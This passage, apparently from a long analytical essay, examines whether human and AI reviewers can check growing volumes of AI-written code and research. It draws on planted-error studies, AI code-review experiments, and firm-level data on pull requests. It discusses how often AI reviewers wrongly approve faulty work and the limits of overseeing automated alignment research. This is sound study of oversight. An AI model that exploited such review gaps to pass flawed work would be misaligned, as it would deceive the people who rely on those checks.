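|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

Godlee and colleagues sent their test paper to 420 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal, and 221 replied. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped them find more errors. Schroter and colleagues trained some of their 607 reviewers between the first paper and the second, in a workshop or through self-study, but the training made little difference. In a third experiment, *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (Baxt and colleagues, 1998), reviewers of an invented manuscript missed about two-thirds of its major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support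 the conclusions.

These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven. In Schroter and colleagues' experiment, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted that the trial's randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

But most papers don't contain nine major errors. At a detection rate of 29%, a reviewer would miss a paper's only major error 71% of the time. If three reviewers worked independently and every error were equally hard to find, all three would miss it 36% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors.

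### Two AI-written papers and their expert reviewers

AI systems have written papers that passed peer review. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results are weak evidence of quality. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. NeurIPS doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line, and its experiments suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted.

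Kirgis and colleagues therefore looked for reviewers who knew the exact question. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. An author of each original submission then reviewed the agent's version. Viet Nguyen gave one paper a 1 out of 6 and David Africa gave the other a 2, both clear rejections.

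Nguyen's paper was about a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops, based on the model's internal workings. It tried a handful of internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". A careful reader from another field could have made the same objection.

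His other criticisms took more knowledge. The paper recommended an alarm that didn't use the model's internals, and Nguyen recognised it as either an existing method or part of another one. The main text and the appendix described different versions of it. The paper claimed that this alarm beat two established methods, but it compared them only on data that the agent had artificially altered. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on those data and 0.60 on real data. The agent had also written its own version of one of the established methods instead of using the published code, so a reader couldn't tell whether that comparison was fair.

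In the second paper, the agent tested whether developers can control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent trained models on text in a certain style, such as cheerful or formal, then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that style. Africa pointed out that this is close to circular, because a model may copy the vocabulary without acquiring the trait. The five main traits seemed hand-picked, and the results didn't hold up when the agent tried ten. He also noticed that the paper didn't compare these models with one trained on ordinary text. The agent had failed to produce harmful behaviour in its models, and he thought this was largely because its training sets were small, since he knew the effect was hard to produce.

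Kirgis and colleagues report that the reviews took days and the original research had taken months. If a review took three days and the research took 60 working days, the review ratio would be 5%. This favourable ratio excludes the months both reviewers had already spent on the same question before reading the agent's paper. A reviewer new to the subject would have to do much of that learning first, as with the AES cipher.

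Both reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and could compare them with their own solutions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research, as they acknowledge. They published the full reviews, though, and a second run on Nguyen's question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar weaknesses. Both papers were plainly poor, so the experts' confident rejections don't show how often the same experts would pass a good-looking paper with one serious flaw, which is what the planted-error studies measured.

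### From rerunning to argument

How hard a research claim is to check depends largely on what would settle it. Carlsmith sorts work roughly this way in his analysis of automated alignment research, from tasks where the goal is to improve a single number, through ordinary experimental science, to what he calls conceptual research.

Some claims can be checked just by rerunning the code behind them. The agent that wrote about the alarm also wrote a script to regenerate its results, so anyone with enough computing power can confirm the score of 0.76 on artificial data. This is a bounded check, like running a proof through Lean. It catches invented figures and faulty arithmetic, but it would not expose the circular measure in the personality paper, which would give the same result every time.

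Other claims go beyond the data that came with them, and checking them takes a new experiment. For example, a single working signal would refute the claim that no internal signal can reveal a loss of accuracy, but finding one could take another research project. A thorough check can take longer than the original work. Carlsmith is optimistic about experimental science because experts in these fields have made clear progress and often reach agreement. He expects checking to be harder where experiments are difficult, as in neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled trials.

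The hardest claims to check are those that people can assess only by thinking and arguing about them. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, no AI system could argue well enough to test the idea. Carlsmith counts their proposal as conceptual research. Later experiments have tested parts of it, so a claim can become easier to check as technology improves. But a company that had to decide in 2018 whether to rely on debate could not have waited for those experiments. Carlsmith considers people's record on such questions weak, citing persistent disagreements in philosophy, politics and predictions about the future. Reviewers in these fields seldom find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to improve.

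When people can't judge an output well, they can give more weight to the process that produced it. An invented citation, for example, may not affect a paper's results, but it strongly suggests that nobody opened the source, and a reader might reasonably wonder what else nobody checked. Kirgis and colleagues went further and read the agents' logs. One agent had planned about 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five, which a reader couldn't have learned from the finished paper.

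Carlsmith treats judging an AI system's process as a question about generalisation. People can observe how the system behaves on work they can check, then ask whether it will behave the same way on work they can't. To find out, they might test it under many conditions or examine its internal workings. Good results on the work they can check are easier to trust as a guide to the rest when the two kinds of work are similar. An agent that reports its experiments honestly, as these two did, may still have poor judgement about which experiments to run.

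Carlsmith suggests first automating the kinds of research that are easier to check, then using the results to improve ways of checking the rest. Automated researchers could, for example, run many trials to find out when debate leads a judge to the right answer. He concedes that such trials are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where people seldom agree on the right answer. In those subjects, researchers might have to try a method on questions with known answers and hope that it works as well on questions without them.

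## Whether AI reviewers can do the checking

If AI reviewers catch errors that people miss, a firm can safely use more AI output than its staff have time to read. Otherwise, the firm pays for an extra check that makes it hardly any safer.

### Three models and 90 patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three of Anthropic's models reviewed 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites, in November 2026. AI agents had written the patches to fix reported problems, and all 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. After applying stronger tests and rechecking every result, the researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the problem report and the code, and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that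 controls how much work the model does before answering.

| Model | False-acceptance rate, low effort | False-acceptance rate, high effort | False-alarm rate, high effort | Average cost of a high-effort review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped, but every setting passed at least 45% of the wrong patches. The researchers registered their plan in advance only for Opus, so the results for the other two models are more tentative.

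To see what these rates mean for a user, take Opus at high effort. It passed 25 of the 55 wrong patches (β = 0.455) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (α = 0.057). The stronger tests reject about 16.7% of all the Django patches that pass the ordinary ones, so w = 0.167. The formula for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong then gives:

(0.167 × 0.455) / (0.167 × 0.455 + 0.833 × 0.943) ≈ 0.088

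In a batch of 1,000 patches, Opus would reject 91 wrong ones and about 48 correct ones, and accept 76 wrong ones. The review would cost about $120 and cut the share of wrong patches from about 17% of those submitted to about 9% of those accepted. If half of the submitted patches were wrong, about a third of the accepted ones would be wrong.

### What counts as a missed fault

Across all models and settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch. Of these, 163 named a specific concern about how the code worked, and 111 described the defect that made the patch wrong. A user who read the comments as well as the verdict would have had a warning in those cases. But the researchers didn't count how often models raised similar concerns about correct patches they accepted, so it isn't clear how useful such warnings would be.

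The models may also have been right to accept some of these patches. For 32 of the 55, the problem report may not require what the failing test checks. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23 wrong patches (35%), Sonnet 9 (39%) and Haiku 11 (48%). With so few patches, the results no longer show that high effort beats low effort for any model. Opus 5.5 itself judged what each report required, and no person has checked its judgements.

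The researchers had already changed 11 of their original 90 labels. They reclassified seven patches as correct because each patch's test required a detail the report never mentioned, such as the wording of a message. They made these changes after seeing the reviews, which could have favoured the models, but they rechecked every patch, and the main conclusions were the same under the original labels.

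Opus had also memorized many of the official repairs in training. Given only the problem report, it reproduced about two-thirds of the changed lines that the report didn't contain. At high effort, it approved 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose official repair it had fully memorized, and 31% of the other wrong patches. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized repair, and those problems may also have been harder to review. The rates could differ for private code that no model has been trained on.

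Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that runs coding agents and puts every change through an AI review, and Zhang is also part of the project. Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper. These are reasons for caution, but the researchers published most of their data, and their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard does little to promote their tool.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

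A firm could add a second AI reviewer and accept only what both approve. How much this helps depends on how the second reviewer does on the wrong outputs that got past the first:

share of wrong outputs both pass = first reviewer's false-acceptance rate × second reviewer's rate on the wrong outputs the first passed

Suppose two AI reviewers each pass 40 of 100 wrong outputs. If their errors are independent, the second passes 40% of the 40 that the first missed, and 16 get through. If the outputs that the first missed are also hard for the second, it might pass 70% of them, and 28 get through. If both miss the same ones, all 40 get through and the second review adds nothing.

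The Django experiment shows how large this effect can be. Opus at medium effort passed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort passed 28. If their errors had been independent, both would have passed about 13 of the same patches, but they both passed 21. Adding Haiku as a second reviewer would have cut the number of wrong patches getting through by about a fifth, rather than the half expected from independent errors.

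Some of that overlap may come from the labels. If a test checks for something nobody asked for, two models can both be right to accept the patch and still appear to share a mistake. Different reviewers, including people, also miss hard faults for the same reason as each other.

Asking the same model again may help even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20. With a sample this small, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

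Requiring two approvals can also raise the false-alarm rate. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct outputs, together they reject 19%. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if it finds different faults without adding many false alarms.

### AI reviews of research papers

AI reviewers of papers also repeat one another, but they raise many valid points that people don't. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

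The scientists judged 82% to 86% of each model's criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79% for the one they rated worst. The models' correct criticisms were more likely than the best reviewer's to be about something important.

No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of these were correct. AI reviewers can examine material that people often have no time for. For one paper on simulating molecules, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and argued that a central calculation could crash when the simulation had added many similar molecular shapes.

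The AI reviewers overlapped with each other much more than people did. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. Part of this difference arises because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging about four points while the human reviews averaged about nine. Two five-point reviews that share three points have 3 matching pairs out of 25, or 12%, while two ten-point reviews that share three have 3 out of 100, or 3%.

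A single AI reviewer made about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, about the same share as another human reviewer did. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore reduce the variety of points only a little, but replacing all three would reduce it much more, since the three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the points the human reviewers made.

The scientists judged what reviewers wrote, so their ratings can't show how many errors everyone missed. To count those, researchers have to use papers with known errors.

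*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of an AI review system on papers with known errors. A language model made 783 faulty versions of published papers, inserting one error into each. The review system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single request to a model. It found 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those affecting a paper's significance. An earlier stage of the system had spotted 53% of the significance errors, but the final reviews omitted some of them.

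These rates are well above the 25% to 33% of errors that human reviewers found in the medical-journal experiments, but the papers and the errors were very different. The test also used a language model to decide whether each review had found the error, and didn't count false alarms.

Biswas and colleagues built an AI review system for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. It reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under $1 each. Every paper still had at least two human reviewers, and the AI gave no scores. In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and made too much of minor issues. Among committee members, 47% said the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to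 catch, and 49% said it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

### Helping authors before they submit

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives its review privately to the authors, who can fix problems before anyone else sees the paper. It divides a paper into sections, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and combines the results into one report.

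Google first tried the tool at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that 97% of the authors who answered a survey found it helpful. One wrote that the tool had found a simple bug that the authors had missed for months and that made a proof entirely wrong. A larger trial followed at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and NeurIPS and ICLR have since offered the tool to their authors.

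*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of the STOC respondents said the tool found a problem in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 35% of respondents with theoretical results said the same, and 31% of those with experiments ran new ones because of the feedback.

Satisfaction is harder to measure. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues say in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 73% of 869 ICML respondents found the feedback "very" or "mostly" helpful, but Google's later paper reports 91% of 733. The tool reviewed about 4,500 ICML papers, so most authors didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually pleased or annoyed.

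Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of those at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. A common complaint was that the tool marked valid proofs as wrong. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff point out that the submitting authors, as experts, could readily recognise such mistakes. Authors can do this more easily than most readers because they have spent months on the proof.

Google also tested the tool on 29 mathematical errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers. The tool found 26 of them, while the same underlying model found 16 when given a single request. Every paper in the test had an error, so the test did not measure a false-alarm rate.

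Running a simple reviewer many times may find more errors, but it creates a lot of work for the user. Jayaram and colleagues consider a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Ten runs would give the user about 100 suggestions, which would take nearly 17 hours to check at ten minutes each. If the runs were independent, there would still be a 35% chance that all of them missed the critical error.

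### Whether people check better with an AI critic

An AI critic helps a person only if it points out real errors without distracting them from others. OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early success from 2024, caught about 85% of the planted bugs in the experiment described earlier, where paid reviewers caught about 25%, according to IEEE Spectrum. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims. They seem to have helped mainly by discarding its mistakes.

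A later experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. Twenty-nine experts reviewed programs, some starting from a language model's review. Those who did tended to focus on the places the model had pointed out and search less elsewhere. They found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

Searching separately worked best in Myers's experiment, and a user could imitate this by reading the code before opening the AI's review. This might keep the AI from narrowing the user's search, but it gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

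How much people trust an AI reviewer also depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in AI-written answers. People relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that help is useful when it lets people verify an answer for themselves.

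Conferences have run much larger trials, but these tested narrower kinds of help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one at ICLR 2025, where an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer and, in a blind comparison, more informative. The trial shows that AI can improve how people write reviews, but not that it helps them find more errors in papers.

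At ICML 2026, the same researchers compared reviewers who could use language models for limited help with reviewers who were banned from using them. The permitted help included explaining a paper and polishing a review, but not judging the paper. Allowing this help made almost no difference to scores, acceptance decisions or reviewers' confidence. In a survey afterwards, 23% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, and 37% of those allowed limited help admitted a forbidden use. This rule-breaking makes the trial a weaker test of even the permitted help.

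OpenAI describes its use of AI code review in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). By October 2025, its reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to just over half of its comments. OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers tend to ignore a tool that often wastes their time.

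That choice makes sense for a reviewer that assists people, but it is riskier if nobody else reads the code. Programmers' responses don't show how often the reviewer accepts faulty code, because programmers respond only to faults the reviewer mentions. They may also change code to satisfy an incorrect comment.

### Decisions left to the user

An AI reviewer's rejection is often easier to check than its approval. In the Django experiment, 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews included a demonstration a user could rerun, such as an input and the output it produced. An approval might be based on careful tests or on almost no work. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches, six of them wrong, without using any of the extra reasoning available to it.

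A demonstration shows that a problem exists, but the user still has to decide how much it matters. In 18 of the 27 cases where a model rejected a correct patch, it did so because of a real defect that the project's official repair also had. The models described the code accurately but set a stricter standard than the project did. A user who wanted a quick repair might accept such a patch and deal with the defect later, while a bank might refuse it.

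Reviewing research papers requires similar decisions. In written comments on the AAAI reviews, the most common complaint was that the reviews judged novelty, significance and overall impact poorly. An AI reviewer may correctly point out that a paper omits a comparison, but an editor still has to decide whether the result is worth publishing without it.

Users can make some of these decisions in advance by writing a clearer specification and telling the AI reviewer which faults should block a change. Reviews may also raise questions the user hadn't thought of. If a hotel never said whether guests may cancel on the day they arrive, an AI reviewer can point out that the booking system lets them, but the hotel has to decide whether to allow it.

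## Whether review keeps pace as tasks grow longer

AI systems can give their users more to check in two ways, by finishing more tasks or by finishing longer ones. Suppose a reviewer has H hours a day for checking, and r is the review ratio. A task that would take a skilled person L hours to do takes r × L hours to check, so:

skilled hours of work a reviewer can check per day = H / r

With four hours a day and a ratio r of 0.25, the reviewer can check 16 skilled hours of work a day, which could be sixteen one-hour tasks or one sixteen-hour task. If r stays the same as tasks grow longer, the reviewer falls behind only when the total exceeds 16 hours a day. If an AI system does 32 skilled hours of work a day, half of it goes unchecked, whether it arrives as 32 tasks or as two.

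Real reviewers often have less time than this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people who review code at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. If review takes 27% as long as the work itself, as in GDPval, a reviewer with eight hours a week could check about 30 hours of skilled work, which is less than one full-time colleague produces. GDPval covers many professions, so the ratio for code may be quite different.

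### Whether the ratio rises with length

As tasks get longer, r may rise because more of their parts can interact badly, as in Bun. But r could also fall, because a reviewer has to learn the background to a sixteen-hour task only once, rather than learning a new background for each of sixteen unrelated one-hour tasks. Some long tasks also produce something that a bounded check can verify, such as a proof in Lean.

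A slight trend in the ratio of checking time to task length matters a great deal for long tasks. Suppose a task that is L hours long takes 0.25 × Lᵏ hours to check. If k is 1, the ratio is always 25%. The ratio rises with task length if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

| Time to do the task | Time to check it, k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
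| 16 hours | 2.3 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 160 hours | 14.5 hours | 40 hours | 110 hours |
| 1,024 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours | 1,024 hours |

Checking six months of full-time work takes as long as doing it if k is 1.2, but less than two weeks if k is 0.8.

GDPval can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because its average task took less than a working day and its 27% compares two averages for the whole set. The only estimates for longer work are rough and vary widely. Leike's figures for NeurIPS papers give about 1%, and the expert reviews of the two AI-written papers might come to 5%. For Bun, reading the new code once would have taken 84% as long as Sumner's estimate for writing it by hand.

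These estimates differ mostly because they describe different kinds of check. Conference reviewers don't verify every line, and the two experts had already spent months on the same questions. A ratio also means little without its false-acceptance rate, since anyone can get r close to zero by approving everything. To find out whether r rises with task length, researchers could plant faults in tasks of different lengths and record how long reviewers need to catch the same share of them.

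### How long AI systems' tasks have become

METR estimates the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By May, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the May figure is a lower bound and gives little indication of the horizons of models released since.

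One sixteen-hour task would fill the day of the reviewer in the first example. But a 50% horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time, so a user who delegates tasks that long should expect half the outputs to be wrong. If the reviewer from the 100-output example checked them, about 31% of the accepted outputs would still be wrong. The horizon also depends on who or what judges success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was much shorter when project maintainers judged its work than when automatic tests did.

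Long tasks also put more at stake in each decision. Suppose each hour of work has a 2% chance of still containing a serious error after review, independently of the rest. A user who delegates sixteen separate one-hour tasks can expect to lose about 2% of them. A single sixteen-hour task has a 28% chance of containing at least one such error, and an error in the first hour may spoil everything the AI built on it.

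### One company that tripled its output

The best evidence on volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI, and the company put no limit on spending on AI tools.

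Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review, meaning a person wrote a comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

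Percentages alone don't show how the counts changed, because the total number of pull requests was growing. The table converts them to counts per 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

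So people commented on more pull requests, but the increase was far less than threefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if each reviewer has a fixed amount of attention. Reviewers may still have read those pull requests carefully before approving them, but He and colleagues had no way to tell.

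The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, the time needed to read one properly rose from about 10 minutes to 18, so a reviewer with twice as many to read needed about three and a half times as long. This estimate is rough because a few very large changes can account for much of the code.

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they can't rule out slower damage. The company is also an unusually favourable case because it had many new code repositories, where AI helped most. In its older repositories, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

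### Slower review at 655 firms

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, reached a different conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, to compare firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes the 14 November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026.

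In that version, pull requests rose by 35.7% after adoption and lines of code by 44%. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper and concluded that the typical firm "responds by reading harder".

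The paper's figures have changed as its data have grown. According to Jellyfish, a preliminary version covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that in a later version, with data to March 2026, comments per pull request rose by 35% and the average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. The later figures all moved in the same direction, but their exact sizes are provisional.

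Longer waits to merge a change are weak evidence that people read more carefully, because most of a ten-day wait is not spent reading. Waiting times can rise steeply as reviewers approach their limit. In a standard queueing model, if reviewers can handle ten changes a day and eight arrive, each change takes half a day on average to get through review. If nine arrive, the average doubles to a full day, even though reviewers read no more carefully.

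Better evidence for Woodruff's view comes from UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which reports that, in the version with data to March, the share of pull requests for which reviewers required changes nearly doubled. This may be because AI-written code needed more correction, but someone still had to notice the problems.

The rise in comments is harder to interpret because it may include comments by AI agents, which left 23.3% of all review comments, according to UA.News. If the 35% rise includes those, and firms had no AI comments before, comments by people rose by only about 3.5% per pull request (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). He et al. excluded comments by bots, which made up about half of all comments at their company.

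### Why the two studies might differ

Much of the difference could come from how much the reviewers' workload grew. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so review labour at the typical firm grew almost exactly as fast as the code. The company that He and colleagues studied had 50% more reviewers but three times as many pull requests, so review could not have kept pace there unless each reviewer spent far more time on it.

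Finding more reviewers may get harder as output grows. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Firms can move programmers from writing to reviewing fairly quickly, but learning an unfamiliar part of a large program takes much longer.

Timing may matter too. At He and colleagues' company, output kept rising for months after each developer started using AI, and human review was thinnest at the end. The average over 655 firms includes many at an earlier stage. If timing matters, more of them may come to resemble that company as their output grows. But the company had a public target for merged pull requests and none for review, which gave its staff a reason to approve quickly that most firms may lack. Woodruff adds that firms willing to pay for software like Jellyfish's are probably more disciplined than average.

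The studies agree about individual changes. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments. Some changes can therefore get slower review with more comments while others get no human review.

### What reverts and bug reports miss

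Both studies measure quality by what people noticed afterwards. A fault is counted as a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of writing a fix. Undoing a large change is awkward once other code depends on it, and AI has made fixes quick to write. At the company He and colleagues studied, heavy AI use went with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers had no records of what each fix was for, so they couldn't tell whether the developers were repairing new faults or finally getting to old ones.

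Bug reports have similar gaps. The hotel's guests will complain if the booking system charges them for an extra night, but they won't report a security flaw that they never trigger. The flaw in OpenBSD had lasted 27 years. A count of reports also gives a misspelt label the same weight as a lost database. Chen and Stratton have no data on outages, but in one of their 21 interviews, an engineer said that AI-written changes had caused outages, after which the company required a senior colleague to approve any AI-written code.

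A flat revert rate can also hide weaker review if the AI is improving. In the opening example, 20 of 100 outputs were wrong and the reviewer passed 40% of those, so 8 wrong outputs got through. If a better model gets only 10 wrong and a busier reviewer passes 80% of them, 8 still get through. The reviewer now catches 20% of the errors instead of 60%, but no one could tell from the accepted work. The weaker review would show only when the AI made more errors than usual or the firm gave it a harder kind of task.

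Other data suggest some deterioration. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, another company that sells software for tracking engineers' work, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review times were 91% longer and they had 9% more bugs. These teams may have differed from the others in other ways besides their use of AI. Bugs also rose much less than pull requests, which might mean that the code was good, that reviewers caught most faults, or that many faults had yet to appear.

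### Code written and software released

If review and the other steps after coding can't keep up, firms would be expected to produce much more code but not much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The number of saved code changes rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Alongside that 180% rise, the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

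Pull requests also seem to have grown. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases with agents that work alongside a developer in real time. If all those lines ended up in pull requests, the average one contained about five times as many lines as before.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the "weak-link" hypothesis, which holds that the slowest steps in a process limit its output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the work of making software. If the share were 30% and AI made that part instantaneous, the other 70% would take as long as before, so a team could finish at most 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as much in the same time. A 30% rise in releases is not far below that limit of 43%.

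So releases could lag far behind code even if review had not slowed, because people also have to agree on what to build and make sure it works for customers. Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work, since one may contain anything from a single correction to a year of new features. Chen and Stratton's results bear more directly on review. Along with the much longer waits for approval, they found that firms completed 13.7% more tasks after adopting agents, a result of borderline statistical significance.

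IT Brew reports that in a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, 85% said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab sells tools for reviewing and validating code, so it benefits from that answer.

Woodruff thinks the greater danger is pressure to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A manager who sees those numbers could shorten the time to approval by investing in better tests and smaller changes, or by letting more changes through automatically.

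### How teams ration review

Some teams limit what reaches reviewers. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, compares adding review capacity to buying a bigger bathtub, which still overflows if the tap stays on. OpenClaw, an open-source project he mentions, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. If 20 changes arrive each day and reviewers can handle 16, the backlog grows by four a day. A project can stop this by automatically closing pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust, but it will also lose some good contributions from newcomers.

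Employers can't turn their own staff away, but they can ask them to do more before submitting code. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated moving work from the reviewer to the author among the most helpful strategies, along with more support for review from employers. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their code through rounds of AI review before asking a colleague to review it. This makes sense when the author understands the change, but reviewers they interviewed complained that some authors took too little responsibility for what the AI had written. The ratings reflect what developers believed had helped, and only 9% of those invited took part.

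Teams that used AI to review pull requests had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than teams that didn't. The teams under the most pressure may have been the most eager to adopt AI review, which would hide a real benefit. But an AI reviewer also produces comments that someone has to read, and its approvals are too unreliable to replace a person's on important changes.

Reviewers tend to find a larger share of the defects in a small change, as Baum and colleagues' experiment showed. Splitting a 400-line change into eight parts can therefore help them catch more, although the total reading time is still two hours at 200 lines an hour. So far, AI seems to be making changes larger, since pull requests grew at He and colleagues' company and on the teams that Faros AI studied.

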